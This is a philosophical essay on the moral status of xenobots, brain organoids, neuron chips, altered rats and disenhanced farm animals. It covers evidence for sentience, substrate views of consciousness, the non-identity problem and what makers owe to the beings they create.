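Gellers and Hoły-Łuczaj (2026), in *Consider the xenobot*, use xenobots to challenge environmental philosophers who exclude all technology from moral concern. In a conference draft of the article, Gellers and Hoły-Łuczaj try to find conditions so strict that any environmental philosopher would have to accept a machine that met them. The draft lists the conditions twice, and only the second list includes naturalness. Taken together, the lists require the thing to:

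- be an individual;
- be alive;
- pursue biological goals that are not arbitrary, such as preserving or copying itself; and
- be natural, in the sense of having come into existence without human intervention.

A xenobot meets the first condition in the ordinary sense, because it is a separate object that someone can count and follow. Whether it is also a biological individual is disputed.

If having living cells were enough to meet the second condition, a xenobot would meet it, but a skin graft would also be alive in the same sense. The condition therefore presumably concerns the whole xenobot. Gellers and Hoły-Łuczaj concede that xenobots might not seem alive to an ordinary observer, even though they move, heal and replicate.

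For the third condition, they cite xenobots' ability to move, repair themselves, act in groups and replicate. Self-repair is the best evidence, because it helps preserve the xenobot. Movement is weaker evidence, since beating cilia push a ball of cells through water whether or not this benefits the ball. The draft also describes replication as clusters of cells breaking off from an organism, but the xenobots replicated by heaping up loose cells that people supplied. So it is not clear that xenobots have a goal of reproducing.

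A xenobot fails the fourth condition, since even the self-forming kind exists only because someone cut tissue from a frog embryo. A philosopher who insists on naturalness can therefore deny that xenobots have moral status while accepting everything Gellers and Hoły-Łuczaj report about them.

Gellers and Hoły-Łuczaj respond that naturalness should not be a condition, and give three kinds of argument:

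- Philosophers of technology already take a broader view of what people can have obligations to.
- In the Anthropocene, a proposed name for the period in which human activity dominates natural processes, nature and technology are too entangled to separate.
- Western philosophers have neglected other traditions, such as Shinto, in which natural and artificial things alike have a spirit.

They say anyone who wants to exclude technology must refute all of these arguments. That requirement is too strict, because a critic could accept the facts about the Anthropocene and still deny that they support the conclusion. Plastic is now mixed into rivers and soil all over the world, but that doesn't mean it matters for its own sake. The example of the dog and the wolf is a simpler reason to reject naturalness as a condition. But even without that condition, biocentrists could doubt that a xenobot has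 goals of its own.

In the draft, Gellers and Hoły-Łuczaj consider whether xenobots might deserve moral concern for what they do for ecosystems or patients, but set this possibility aside for now because xenobots cannot yet help either. In any case, usefulness would give people a reason to protect xenobots for the sake of whoever benefits, as they protect a water pump.

They settle on a much weaker condition, "being in existence". They think a xenobot deserves some consideration because it is a physical thing that people can damage or destroy. Following the philosopher Benjamin Hale, they then separate three questions: whether a thing deserves consideration at all, which of its features people should consider, and how much weight those features have. Once a xenobot qualifies for consideration by existing, its abilities to move, heal and replicate become relevant to how people should treat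 it.

But a paperclip also exists, and someone can bend or destroy it. Gellers and Hoły-Łuczaj can reply that a xenobot has abilities that a paperclip lacks, so there is more to consider. They must still explain why healing matters when rusting doesn't. If the reason is that healing is good for the xenobot itself, they need the biocentrist claim that mere existence was supposed to replace. The neuron chip and the plastic case around it both exist, so we can't use this condition to decide whether the neurons deserve more consideration than the case.

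They conclude that it is wrong to stop a xenobot from moving, healing or replicating without a good reason, but they don't say how good the reason must be. A researcher would need such a reason to rinse out a dish of xenobots after an experiment. If needing the dish for the next experiment is enough, their conclusion would change little in the laboratory.

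## What each category tells us about the capacity to feel

A researcher who rinses out a dish of xenobots probably assumes that they feel nothing. If she is right, and only sentient beings have moral status, then she does not wrong them, however they came to exist. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026), in *Artificial Persons*, report that moral standing is more often based on sentience than on consciousness alone, because pleasure and pain lead more directly to moral claims than neutral experience does. They disagree with the sentience requirement, and think that something without feelings could be a person if it had a sense of justice and its own conception of a good life. No rat, xenobot or neuron chip comes close to meeting those conditions, so their disagreement makes little difference here.

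Sentience may not settle every moral question. *Future challenges for UK regulation of brain organoid research* notes Jeff McMahan's view that killing a cow is less serious than killing a person, although it is harder to believe that the cow's physical suffering matters less than a person's. Evidence that an organoid could suffer would therefore be a reason to spare it pain, but not necessarily a reason to keep it alive.

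If moral status depends on sentience, calling something a living machine or a modified organism can't determine its status, but the category could be evidence of whether it feels. Similarly, a forager who can't test a mushroom for the death cap's toxin should pay attention to its species, even though the toxin causes the harm and the name doesn't.

### What an altered animal keeps

The evidence that ordinary rats feel pain is good. Their nervous systems resemble ours in many relevant ways, and they act as if pain matters to them. In 2001 Francis Colpaert and his colleagues reported that rats with arthritis drank more of a solution containing the painkiller fentanyl than healthy rats did. An altered rat usually inherits the benefit of this evidence:

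1. Ordinary rats can probably feel, judging by their behaviour and nervous systems.
2. This rat was an ordinary rat before someone altered it.
3. The alteration left intact the parts of the nervous system that made feeling likely.
4. Therefore this rat can probably feel too.

For a rat that someone edited as a fertilised egg, the second step would say that it would otherwise have become an ordinary rat.

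The third step can fail for one kind of feeling without failing for the rest. Some people inherit two faulty copies of a gene called SCN9A and feel no pain when they are cut or burned, although they can still be frightened or sad. If the same gene were disabled in a rat, we would have much less reason to think that a burn hurt it, but no less reason to think that it could be afraid.

The conclusion is also only as strong as the first step, and it is much less certain that cockroaches feel anything. Suppose someone puts the chance at 30 per cent and thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that inserting the antenna wires would destroy the capacity. The chance that the wired insect can feel is then 0.30 × 0.99, or just under 30 per cent, so the wiring barely changes the estimate.

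An engineer who calls the steered rat a robot has no new evidence that it can't feel pain, because the thin electrodes replaced almost none of its brain. The method even relied on the rat's willingness to work for reward pulses. The rat may not have enjoyed them, since the neuroscientist Kent Berridge has shown that the brain systems for wanting something can be active without pleasure.

The rat with a human graft also keeps most of its original brain. The researchers found no sign of human abilities in these rats, so the human cells are not good evidence of human feelings, nor are they a reason to doubt that the rat has a rat's feelings. Since activity in the graft could guide the animal's licking, the simplest assumption is that anything the graft contributes to feeling is part of what the rat feels.

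With an organoid, the argument fails at the second step. Its cells come from a human donor who can feel, but the organoid itself was never a human being or part of anyone's brain. We therefore can't presume either that an organoid can feel or that it can't, so researchers have to judge it by its structure and activity.

Kind is useful evidence because nobody knows exactly which features of a nervous system produce feeling. Whatever those features are, a rat that can feel has them, and a small alteration will probably leave them in place. An assembled system might lack one without anyone noticing. If researchers knew everything relevant about a body's present state, its origin would tell them nothing more:

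P(feels | present state, origin) = P(feels | present state),

where the vertical line means "given". This assumes that feeling depends on how a body is now and not on its past. In the two-route example the bodies match exactly, so on this assumption either both can feel or neither can. The first laboratory can't claim the presumption for its body just because it started with a cockroach.

### Why behaviour is poor evidence in a dish

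As Iglesias explains in a 2023 prize essay from Oxford, the philosopher John Danaher thinks that if something consistently behaves like a being with moral status, people should grant it the same status. Danaher calls this ethical behaviourism and defends it partly because people can observe behaviour.

Lavazza and Reichlin (2023), in *Human Brain Organoids*, object that this approach wrongly excludes organoids, which have no way of acting on their surroundings. They add that it confuses what gives a being moral status with the signs people use to detect it. A surgical patient whose anaesthetic has failed may be in terrible pain but unable to show it because of a muscle relaxant.

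Neurons on a chip act on something, but software determines what effect their activity has. In the Pong experiment, swapping the two motor regions in the program would have made the same spikes move the paddle the other way. By contrast, a rat that pulls its paw off a hot plate uses its own muscles to protect its own skin.

The usual follow-up tests don't work in a dish either. Researchers can observe whether a rat guards a wound, or how much food it will give up to avoid a shock, but a neuron culture can do neither. Adding a painkiller wouldn't reveal much, because opioids change the firing of any neuron with the right receptors, whether or not anything is in pain.

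Complex responses can also occur without awareness. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (Kagan, Earp and colleagues, 2025) discusses people with blindsight, who have damage to the visual cortex. Some respond to things in front of them while reporting that they see nothing. Visual signals reach deeper parts of the brain, which can trigger movement without conscious sight.

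Kagan and his co-authors are concerned with agency, not feeling, and they propose looking at how a system processes information. They sort systems into three classes:

- Class I systems react to an input and keep no memory of it, like a simple thermostat.
- Class II systems have internal states, but they transform information by fixed rules.
- Class III systems change their own rules as a result of earlier activity.

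They regard the third class as necessary for agency but not sufficient. A culture whose connections change with use might belong to it, but so might ordinary software that learns. Kagan and colleagues say that systems with the same informational properties deserve the same description, but that sharing a description does not make them morally equivalent. That caution seems right, even though Kagan has a commercial interest in neuron chips.

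### What organoids do and what they lack

Organoids generally have no blood vessels, so oxygen has to seep in from the outside, which restricts their growth. Lavazza and Reichlin give the usual size limit as a few millimetres. In Annie Kathuria's laboratory, brainstem organoids about a month old are around a millimetre wide, according to Undark.

Organoids become harder to dismiss as they age. Undark reports that those older than nine months show some characteristics that brain cells normally have only after birth. *Assembloid learning*, a 2024 paper, notes that growth factors can speed up maturation. At ten weeks, some organoids show features such as myelination, the wrapping of nerve fibres in an insulating layer, which appears in a fetus only after twenty weeks of gestation. The paper treats this as a reason to ask whether they could be conscious or feel rudimentary pain. But myelin mainly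 makes signals travel faster, and a clump of mature cells a few millimetres wide doesn't amount to a mature brain.

Organoids are also active without any stimulation. Boyd (2024), in *Moral considerability of brain organoids from the perspective of computational architecture*, reviews two main findings:

- Trujillo and colleagues recorded nested oscillations, in which a faster rhythm rises and falls in step with a slower one, in organoids that model the cortex. Simpler balls of neurons did not produce them, which suggests that the cells' arrangement matters.
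- Sharf and colleagues found theta oscillations, a rhythm of a few cycles per second, and a directional flow of activity. Some neurons mainly sent signals, others mainly received them, and others passed them on.

Sharf's group thinks that the theta activity partly resembles patterns in the primate cortex, but Boyd notes that there is no evidence that these organoids had the cortex's six layers. Rhythmic activity is also weak evidence of feeling, because during many epileptic seizures neurons fire in a strong rhythm while the patient is unconscious.

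Some researchers have suggested using the perturbational complexity index, which doctors developed to assess patients who can't respond. It works roughly as follows:

1. A magnetic pulse briefly stimulates the patient's cortex.
2. Electrodes on the scalp record how the response spreads.
3. A program calculates how far it can compress the recording.

The score is high when the response is both widespread and varied, and low when the response stays in one place or is the same everywhere, because it then compresses easily. Conscious adults score highly, and their scores fall as anaesthesia deepens.

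Researchers have since obtained scores above zero from flat cultures of cortical cells. In people such scores would suggest some degree of consciousness, but the researchers did not conclude that their cultures were conscious. Adding chemicals that they expected to raise the scores didn't change them. They suspected that consciousness needs other things, such as the right circuits. Critics have also argued that some plainly unconscious systems, such as sediment, could score above zero. An index that works well on adult patients may mean little for something very unlike them.

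Boyd describes a general problem with judging organoids by their resemblance to human brains. Nearly all the evidence for theories of consciousness comes from adults who can say what they experience. If an organoid shared a feature that merely accompanies consciousness in adults, people might wrongly conclude that it was conscious. They might also fail to recognize consciousness in an organoid if it arose from an unfamiliar structure.

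Boyd recommends looking at how information flows instead. He borrows a theory by Andrew Barron and colleagues that distinguishes five computational architectures in the evolution of nervous systems. Jellyfish have a decentralised architecture, in which signals act mostly nearby. In nematode worms, a central controller coordinates the whole animal. Insects have recurrent circuits, which send signals back to earlier stages and so make working memory and selective attention possible. Boyd compares flat neuron cultures with the jellyfish's decentralised network. He thinks the directional flow in organoids could in theory support responses like a nematode's if the organoids were connected to a virtual environment.

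This comparison is more helpful than asking whether an organoid is a small human brain. It shows what the organoid might be able to compute, but we must still decide how much feeling that computation requires. The comparison doesn't settle whether an organoid feels, because people also disagree about whether nematodes and insects do.

### Human cortex cut off from the brain

One epilepsy surgery provides evidence about isolated brain tissue that is much more developed than any organoid. When a child has severe seizures that drugs can't control, surgeons sometimes perform a hemispherotomy. They cut the connections between the diseased cortex and the rest of the brain, but leave the tissue in the skull with its blood supply. Because the other hemisphere still works, the child remains awake and able to talk about experiences. The disconnected cortex can't move the body, and it receives nothing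 from the senses except, in some patients, signals about smell.

The disconnected hemisphere might still have experiences that nobody can detect. Earlier brain scans had found that networks in it stayed largely intact, including one that is active when people daydream. One of these studies considered whether the hemisphere could be an "island of awareness". But the scans measure blood flow, as Scientific American explains, and the same networks persist during deep sleep and anaesthesia.

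In *Hemispherotomy leads to persistent sleep-like slow waves in the isolated cortex*, Colombo, Favaro and colleagues (2025) examined recordings of electrical brain activity from ten awake children, made before surgery and between about seven months and three years afterwards. Surgeons disconnected a whole hemisphere in seven of the children and a large region at the back of one hemisphere in the other three. An expert removed every stretch of recording that contained epileptic activity.

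The team's main measure was the spectral exponent, which describes how quickly the power of brain waves falls as their frequency rises. If *P* is power and *f* is frequency, then roughly

*P*(*f*) ∝ *f* ˣ,

where the exponent *x* is negative. When *x* is −1, doubling the frequency halves the power. When *x* is −3, doubling the frequency cuts the power to an eighth, so slow waves dominate. The exponent usually becomes more negative in deep sleep and under anaesthesia.

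After surgery it became more negative in the disconnected cortex of all ten children. The team compared the results with recordings from 44 healthy children who had fallen asleep during a test. Nine of the ten values were outside the range for waking children, and the tenth was lower than all but one waking value. The average for the disconnected cortex was between the averages for the two deepest stages of non-dreaming sleep. Simultaneous recordings from each child's opposite hemisphere resembled those of wakefulness.

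The disconnected cortex differed from a naturally sleeping one. Its slow waves were smaller and longer, and it produced no sleep spindles, short bursts of activity that depend on the thalamus, a relay deep in the brain. The opposite hemisphere had also lost the connections between the hemispheres but stayed awake, so Colombo and colleagues think the slowing came mainly from losing input from deeper structures.

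They conclude that awareness in this tissue is probably absent or reduced, and they are right not to claim more. People woken from non-dreaming sleep often say they were experiencing something. In three studies, they reported no experience at all in only 22 to 50 per cent of awakenings. People with Angelman syndrome, a genetic condition, are conscious despite strong slow waves. Activity in the diseased cortex was also somewhat slow before surgery, and scalp electrodes can miss small areas of faster activity.

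The table compares this tissue with a typical organoid.

| | Neural organoid | Disconnected cortex |
|---|---|---|
| Size | A few millimetres | A large region or a whole hemisphere |
| Blood vessels | Generally none | Intact |
| Past connection to a body | None | Years as part of a child's brain |
| Input from deeper brain structures | None, unless someone connects other tissue | Lost in surgery |
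| Activity | Spontaneous spikes and rhythms | Mostly slow waves |

Colombo and his co-authors observe that some arguments against consciousness in organoids don't apply to this cortex, because it developed in contact with a body and the outside world. But if cortex with these advantages settles into a sleep-like state once it loses its deeper connections, being made of living human neurons is not enough for wakeful activity. That makes it less likely that a bare cortical organoid is aware, but it doesn't settle the question, because an organoid is not a scaled-down hemisphere and may behave differently.

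The surgery also shows that altering tissue can remove the basis for presuming it can feel. The cortex was part of a conscious brain before the operation, but its activity was different afterwards. The 2019 pig brains, which gave flat recordings, are a more extreme case. The presumption is stronger for a human graft in a rat than for either of these, because the graft still receives signals from the rat's whiskers.

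### Whether the material matters

A digital copy of a neuron culture could in principle process the same signals. Whether it would be as likely to feel depends on what consciousness requires, which has long been disputed.

John Searle held that consciousness is a biological process, like digestion or photosynthesis, and that brain activity causes it, a view he called biological naturalism. A computer program is a set of rules for manipulating symbols, and as Iglesias points out, people could carry out those rules with water pipes or with stones and a roll of toilet paper. On Searle's view, even a perfect simulation of a brain would not be conscious, just as a simulation of a stomach would not digest food. But he allowed that an artificial brain without living tissue might be conscious if it reproduced whatever the brain does to cause consciousness, just as an artificial heart pumps blood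 without muscle.

The neuroscientist Anil Seth connects consciousness with staying alive. In *Being You* (2021), he argues that the brain's basic task is to regulate the body, and that emotions and moods are the brain's perceptions of how well it is doing this. He doubts that anyone can separate what a brain computes from what it is in the way they can separate a program from the laptop running it. Neurons have to keep themselves alive while they exchange signals, and how they do so affects the signals.

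Milinkovic and Aru (2026) develop a related position they call biological computationalism. They accept that brains compute, but think brains do it differently from digital computers. In brains, separate events such as spikes occur within continuous chemical and electrical changes, large-scale and small-scale processes constantly affect each other, and a limited energy supply shapes all of it. They think a conscious machine might need a different kind of physical system rather than a better program, though they don't claim that consciousness requires carbon.

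Functionalists disagree. They define a mental state by what causes it and what it causes, so they hold that anything with the right organisation would have it. David Chalmers supports this with a well-known thought experiment in which a person's neurons are replaced one at a time with chips that respond exactly as the neurons did. The person still says that the coffee smells good. If their experience faded gradually, they would be sincerely and completely wrong about it while thinking as clearly as ever. It would also be strange for the experience to vanish suddenly with one particular chip. Chalmers concludes that it would probably survive.

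Seth replies that such chips may be impossible. A replacement would have to reproduce everything about a neuron that affects its firing, including its metabolism, and might then have to be something like a living cell. This doesn't refute Chalmers's argument, but it means the argument may not apply to machines that people could build.

The two sides have more in common than their labels suggest. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, 2026), which Seth co-wrote, sets out a framework for assessing artificial intelligence. It arranges theories by the level of organisation that is critical in each, and treats views on which material matters as extra conditions that can apply at several levels. The framework can also be applied to the neuron chip.

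| Critical level | What consciousness would depend on | How the neuron chip compares |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural | What the system does, as seen from outside | It plays a simple game poorly, through software |
| Computational | How it processes information | It has some adaptive responses but no known counterpart to most of what a brain does |
| Causal-structural | How its physical parts affect one another | Real neurons act on one another, but in a small network |
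| Organismic | How a living body regulates itself | It has no body, though each cell maintains itself |
| Organism and environment | How that body deals with its surroundings | It has a closed loop with a game that makes no difference to its survival |

If consciousness requires living matter, the chip avoids the objection that silicon merely simulates neurons, because its neurons are real. But a vat of yeast is also alive, and few people think it is conscious. Even on Seth's account, the chip lacks something important, because its neurons have no body to regulate.

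A little arithmetic shows how much the material could matter. Let *q* be the probability that a culture's organisation would be enough for feeling in suitable material, and let *b* be the probability that only living material is suitable. The culture's chance of feeling is *q*. A digital copy with the same organisation has a chance of

(1 − *b*)*q*.

With invented values of 0.01 for *q* and 0.5 for *b*, the culture has a 1 per cent chance of being able to feel, and the copy has a 0.5 per cent chance. If feeling certainly required living matter, the copy's chance would be zero and the culture's would still be 1 per cent. Using living cells removes one reason to doubt that the culture can feel, but it doesn't supply any organisation the culture lacks.

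Chandaria and colleagues likewise combine the evidence at each level with how likely someone thinks that level is to be the critical one. For present language models, their illustrative results ranged from below 0.01 to about 0.8, depending on the assumptions. They stress that this spread shows how sensitive the answer is to the assumptions and isn't a measured range. An estimate for an organoid would presumably depend on its assumptions too.

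### Disagreement and precaution

*Brain organoids and organoid intelligence*, a 2024 review, says that current organoids "clearly lack" the capacity for consciousness. It mentions other writers who think that organoids' form and function are enough to rule out consciousness. The philosophers Jonathan Birch and Heather Browning, whom Boyd quotes, wrote in 2021 that nobody could rule out that sufficiently sophisticated organoids were already sentient or soon would be.

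These positions are closer than they sound, since Birch and Browning warn about the most sophisticated organoids and the review also raises concerns about future ones. They disagree mainly about how much doubt is acceptable. "Clearly" seems too strong when there is no agreed theory of consciousness, but the missing structures are a good reason to think a simple organoid is very unlikely to be sentient.

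Birch and Browning propose a rule for acting under this uncertainty. If an organoid contains a structure or mechanism that any serious and credible theory treats as sufficient for conscious experience in humans, people should take proportionate steps to regulate research on it. The rule applies even if the theory may be wrong or most scientists don't accept it. They also suggest possible signs of an organoid's welfare, such as which brain regions it resembles and which signalling chemicals it releases.

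Boyd doubts that such signs would be easy to use. Pleasant and unpleasant feelings involve areas throughout the adult brain, so no single region shows that they are present. Organoids also differ from batch to batch, which makes it hard to set a threshold. The rule could apply very widely, because some theories attribute a little consciousness to quite simple systems. Its effect therefore depends on which theories count as credible and which measures count as proportionate.

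In *The Edge of Sentience* (2024), Birch calls something a "sentience candidate" if the evidence shows a realistic possibility of sentience that it would be irresponsible to ignore, and is detailed enough to help people design precautions. He suggests that an organoid becomes a candidate if it develops or is connected to a working brainstem that regulates arousal and produces cycles of sleep and waking. Results from disconnected cortex give this rule some support, because they suggest that cortex needs input from deeper structures to stay in a waking state, but they don't show that a brainstem is enough.

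Niikawa, Hayashi and colleagues (2022), in *Human Brain Organoids and Consciousness*, favour a simpler precaution, which is to treat organoids as conscious if treating them as unconscious might harm them. Researchers could then skip the question of whether organoids have experiences and ask what kinds they could have. This second question is useful because an organoid that could only experience flashes of light would need different protection from one that could feel pain. But it isn't obvious why researchers should treat a very small chance of consciousness as a certainty, and Birch's demand for proportionate measures handles small chances better.

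J. Lomax Boyd and his co-author Lipshitz also think that the kind of experience matters. They identify four qualities that ground moral status:

- an evaluative stance, which means finding things good or bad in a way that can go beyond feeling pain;
- self-directedness, or a relation to oneself;
- agency; and
- other-directedness, a relation to others that goes beyond communicating with them.

They leave out problem-solving, because ordinary computers and flat neuron cultures can already do it. They want researchers to adapt methods from the study of animal consciousness to look for signs of the four qualities in organoids. For example, according to a poster that Boyd (2024) presented, a researcher investigating an evaluative stance would ask whether the organoid makes evaluative decisions, and then compare it with sentient beings that make similar ones. Behaviour in a dish is hard to interpret,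 so the test would be most convincing if the organoid's internal activity also resembled that of the sentient beings.

Boyd and Lipshitz conclude that it is too soon to attribute any moral status to organoids, although that could change. We can accept this conclusion and still take precautions now, just as a driver can slow down near a school without believing that a child is in the road.

Lavazza and Reichlin suggest avoiding the problem by growing organoids without some of the structures that consciousness needs. They add that nobody should use an organoid in research once subjective states have emerged in it. But it is hard to know which structures to leave out. Omitting the brainstem is reasonable on present evidence, but some research depends on including one. Kathuria's model of a fetal brain, for example, contains brainstem tissue. Under Birch's rule, the model would be a sentience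 candidate only if that tissue could regulate arousal, so her team would have to look for cycles of sleep and waking as the tissue matured.

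## What is owed in altering an animal and in making a new being

Two beings can have the same moral status even if people have wronged only one of them. Suppose a surgeon destroys a healthy hen's sight, while another hen hatches blind because her strain is always blind. From then on, the hens feel the same and deserve the same care. But the surgeon's hen lost her sight, which the other hen never had.

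The usual way to explain this is comparative harm. An act harms an animal in this sense if the animal's life goes worse than it would have gone without the act. Where *W* is welfare, or how well a life goes for the one living it, the size of the harm is

*W*(without the act) − *W*(with the act).

To use invented numbers, if the surgeon's hen would have had a life worth 8 and now has one worth 5, the surgeon has harmed her by 3. We can't do the same subtraction for the hen that hatched blind, because she would not have existed if the breeder had used another strain.

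Whether an alteration harms or benefits an animal depends on how the animal would have fared without it, which may differ from how it fared before. A dog with bone cancer walks less well after a vet removes its leg, but the operation benefits the dog if the cancer would soon have killed it.

The line between altered animals and assembled devices has some moral importance here. The rats that Talwar and Chapin's team steered by radio existed before the team implanted the electrodes, so we can ask whether the electrodes made their lives worse. We can't ask the same about making the culture on a CL1, even if it turned out to feel something, because it didn't exist beforehand. Whether we can ask it about a mouse that a technician edited as a fertilised egg depends on whether the mouse already existed at that stage.

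### A poor life or no life

Suppose a company wants to sell a small living creature that can search collapsed buildings. It has a cheap design and a healthy design, which use different cells and would produce different individuals, both able to feel. The cheap creature would live for two years with aching joints. It would still enjoy food and company enough for its life to be worth living, meaning that the good in it outweighs the bad. Call its life +3. The healthy creature would live for five years without pain, a life of +10. The company chooses the cheap design, and the following argument seems to excuse it:

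1. An act harms a being only if it leaves that being worse off than it would otherwise have been.
2. If the company had chosen the healthy design, the cheap creature would never have existed.
3. The cheap creature's life is worth living, so existing is not worse for it than never existing.
4. Therefore the company did not harm it by making it.
5. An act that harms nobody wrongs nobody.
6. Therefore the company wronged nobody.

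Most people would probably still think the company chose badly. The difficulty of saying why is called the non-identity problem, and Derek Parfit gave its best-known treatment in 1984. Palmer (2012), in *Does breeding a bulldog harm it?*, applies it to animals. A pedigree bulldog is prone to hip disease and may struggle to breathe, and studies suggest it will live between 4.6 and 6.7 years, several years less than the average mixed-breed dog. But if the breeder had chosen healthier parents, a different dog would have been born instead of this one.

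Dorf (2018), in *Animal Agriculture and the Non-Identity Problem*, describes a similar defense of eating meat, the claim that farming does animals no harm, or even benefits them, because they would otherwise not have existed. At most, this excuses bringing a calf into existence. Once the calf is alive, a farmer who neglects it makes its life worse than it would have been, so the ordinary comparison applies again. The company likewise harms its creature if it withholds a drug that would ease the aching joints.

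### Explaining what is wrong with the choice

Some philosophers drop the comparison and say that an act harms a being if it puts that being in a bad state. According to Palmer, Elizabeth Harman counts causing pain, disease, deformity or early death as harm, even if the victim could not have existed without it. The company would then need to justify the creature's aching joints, and the fact that the creature would not otherwise have existed might not be enough.

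Harman measures health against what is normal for the species. Palmer objects that whether a breeder has harmed a dog would then depend partly on how long other dogs live. If short-lived dogs sold so well that they became the norm, breeding them would no longer count as harm. The standard is even less useful for a creature of a new design, which has no species to set the norm. Non-comparative harm therefore explains what is wrong with the creature's pain better than what is wrong with its short life, because aching joints are unpleasant whatever is normal.

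Others say a duty can be owed to whoever fits a description, rather than to a particular individual. A couple can leave their car to their fourth child before they know who that will be, and perhaps the company likewise owes good health to "whichever creature we make". But this doesn't show that the cheap creature is worse off than it could have been. Palmer adds that in many breeding cases every animal that fits the description would have the same problem, because people want the feature that causes it, such as the bulldog's flat face.

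Palmer thinks impersonal reasons are more promising. On this approach, an outcome can be worse without being worse for anyone in particular. The company should have chosen the healthy design because a life of +10 is better than a life of +3, no matter whose life it is.

Impersonal reasons also help with a case that is hard to explain by comparative harm. A scientist could breed mice whose genes give them cancer, or give healthy mice a drug that causes the same cancer at the same age. The mice would suffer equally, and it is hard to believe that either method is much worse. Yet only the drugged mice are worse off than they would otherwise have been. If the methods are equally bad, whether the scientist alters an animal or creates one affects who has a complaint, but not how strong the reasons against the act are.

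However, impersonal reasons can justify too much. Palmer imagines a breeder who sells dogs that live happily for two years and then die of a disease within a couple of weeks. The buyers are parents who expect their children to tire of a pet and would not take a longer-lived dog. Since the alternative is no dogs, and these dogs' lives are worth living, adding up welfare favours breeding them. It also favours numbers over quality. A hundred of the company's cheap creatures would have a total welfare of 300, and twenty healthy ones only 200. Parfit called the general form of this result the Repugnant Conclusion.

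Another reply concerns the maker's role. The philosopher David Wasserman argues that a prospective parent should be concerned mainly with the future child's good. Someone who knowingly conceives a child in poor health for convenience may fail in that role even if the child has no complaint. Palmer suggests that people who want a short-lived dog may similarly be unwilling to accept the commitment of keeping a pet. But she notes that the breeder could claim to have thought the matter through and found nothing wrong. To answer the breeder, we need to know what a maker's role requires.

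### What makers owe to what they make

Witkowski and Schwitzgebel (2024), in *The Ethics of Life as It Could Be*, argue that people who create or look after a being may owe it more than a stranger would. They compare these obligations to those of parents and pet owners. A child didn't agree to be born or to depend on anyone, and its parents are responsible for its situation. The same would be true of an artificial creature with needs and its maker. So if being made affects what a being is owed, it may do so by adding to its maker's duties.

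This argument applies only to beings that already count morally for their own sake. The maker of a corkscrew is responsible for its existence but owes it nothing, because nothing can go well or badly for it in a way that matters morally. Witkowski and Schwitzgebel accept this restriction. Their argument therefore implies that if xenobots have interests that count, the laboratory that made them has more reason than anyone else to look after them, but it can't show that xenobots have moral status.

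Makers often don't know whether their creation has such interests. Witkowski and Schwitzgebel recommend not building AI systems when it is unclear whether they would deserve the same consideration as a human being. A similar rule for neural tissue would be stricter than Birch's, which allows research to continue with proportionate precautions. But it would apply only if the tissue might have human-like moral status, which is unlikely for a small organoid.

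Makers and people who alter animals can both be responsible for a being's dependence, so this responsibility doesn't distinguish them either. The scientists who implanted electrodes in rats did not create the rats, but they would have caused any infection around the electrodes. They would owe the rats treatment, just as the company would owe its creature treatment for its joints.

It is less clear who has these duties after a sale. *Reply to Clare Palmer* argues that obligations arising from an animal's dependence belong to its current custodians. This makes sense for feeding and shelter, since a breeder can't feed a dog that now lives with someone else. But if only the company that made a creature knows how to treat its joints, it would be strange for the company to owe the creature nothing after selling it.

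A duty to the creature is harder to use against the original decision, because no creature yet existed to be owed anything. Perhaps the company still does wrong by taking on a duty it knows it can't fulfil. Someone who promises a friend a kidney, knowing he can't donate one, acts badly even if the false hope does the friend good. If makers owe their creatures a reasonably healthy life, choosing the cheap design is wrong for a similar reason. The argument doesn't require the creature to be worse off, but it does require a standard of reasonable health, and people will disagree about where to set it.

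### Animals that feel less

The hardest test of these ideas is a proposal to farm blind hens, which is meant to help them. Hens in crowded barns often peck and injure one another, and some evidence suggests that blind hens cope better with crowding. In 2008 the philosopher Paul Thompson asked what would be wrong with farming blind hens for that reason. He called such changes "disenhancement". Most people find the idea repellent, but the main theories of animal ethics seem to permit it, and Thompson could find no convincing argument against it. *Making Better Sense of Animal Disenhancement* describes this as a conflict between intuition and rational argument.

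People can end up with an animal product and less suffering in three ways, which differ in whether anyone loses anything.

| Procedure | Example | Does an individual lose a capacity? |
|---|---|---|
| Removing a capacity | A surgeon blinds a hen | Yes |
| Breeding animals without it | A farmer buys chicks from a blind strain | No, but each chick's life can still go well or badly |
| Growing tissue that never had it | A laboratory grows muscle for meat | No, and there is probably nobody to feel anything |

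The difference can matter in practice, as it does with cattle horns. *Animal Disenhancement in Moral Context* (Murphy and Kabasenche, 2018) describes dairy cattle that the company Recombinetics edited to grow no horns. Dairy farmers commonly cut or burn horns off, which hurts a calf that could have been left alone. A calf that never grows horns doesn't need the procedure. Few people who object to burning would prefer it to the edit.

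Bernard Rollin, another philosopher, proposed a "Principle of Welfare Conservation" for such changes. As Valerie Racine explains in her commentary on *Animal Disenhancement & Human Enhancement*, it permits a modification if the resulting animals are no more likely to suffer or to lack welfare in other ways. We can apply it by comparing modified animals with unmodified ones, without showing that any particular animal gained or lost. It might permit blind hens if only frustration and pain count as lacking welfare, but might forbid them if missing the pleasures of sight also counts.

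Shriver (2009), in *Knocking out pain in livestock*, argues that people ought to replace factory-farmed animals with ones less able to suffer, if they can. He points out that factory farming causes more suffering now than it did in 1975, when Peter Singer's *Animal Liberation* appeared, despite the movement the book inspired.

Animals that felt no pain might injure themselves. *Pain-free Animals Could Take Suffering Out of Farming* mentions six children from three Pakistani families who had never felt pain because of a genetic mutation. All had cuts and bruises, and one died after jumping off a roof. Shriver therefore proposes removing the unpleasantness of pain but keeping the sensation. Brain research suggests that the two are partly separate, and that the unpleasantness depends especially on the anterior cingulate cortex, towards the front of the brain. In 2002 researchers reported that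 mice lacking two enzymes, AC1 and AC8, reacted normally to sudden heat but much less than usual to lasting inflammation. This is encouraging for Shriver's proposal, although a weaker reaction doesn't prove that the mice minded the pain less.

Murphy and Kabasenche raise the same problem for farm animals. A "stoic" animal might feel as much distress as before and merely stop showing it. Other changes protect an animal without dealing with the cause of the harm. Breeding pigs without tails, for example, prevents tail biting but doesn't remove the pigs' urge to bite.

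Murphy and Kabasenche think producers could be sure of preventing suffering only by creating animals with almost no brain, which the literature calls "animal microcephalic lumps". They object that a farmer could have no meaningful relationship with such a thing. This seems a weak objection to the lumps themselves, because a wheat farmer has no such relationship with wheat and does it no wrong. A lump that feels nothing is morally much closer to cultured meat than to a hen. The objection is stronger against partial changes, which could leave an animal able to suffer while making its keeper less likely to notice.

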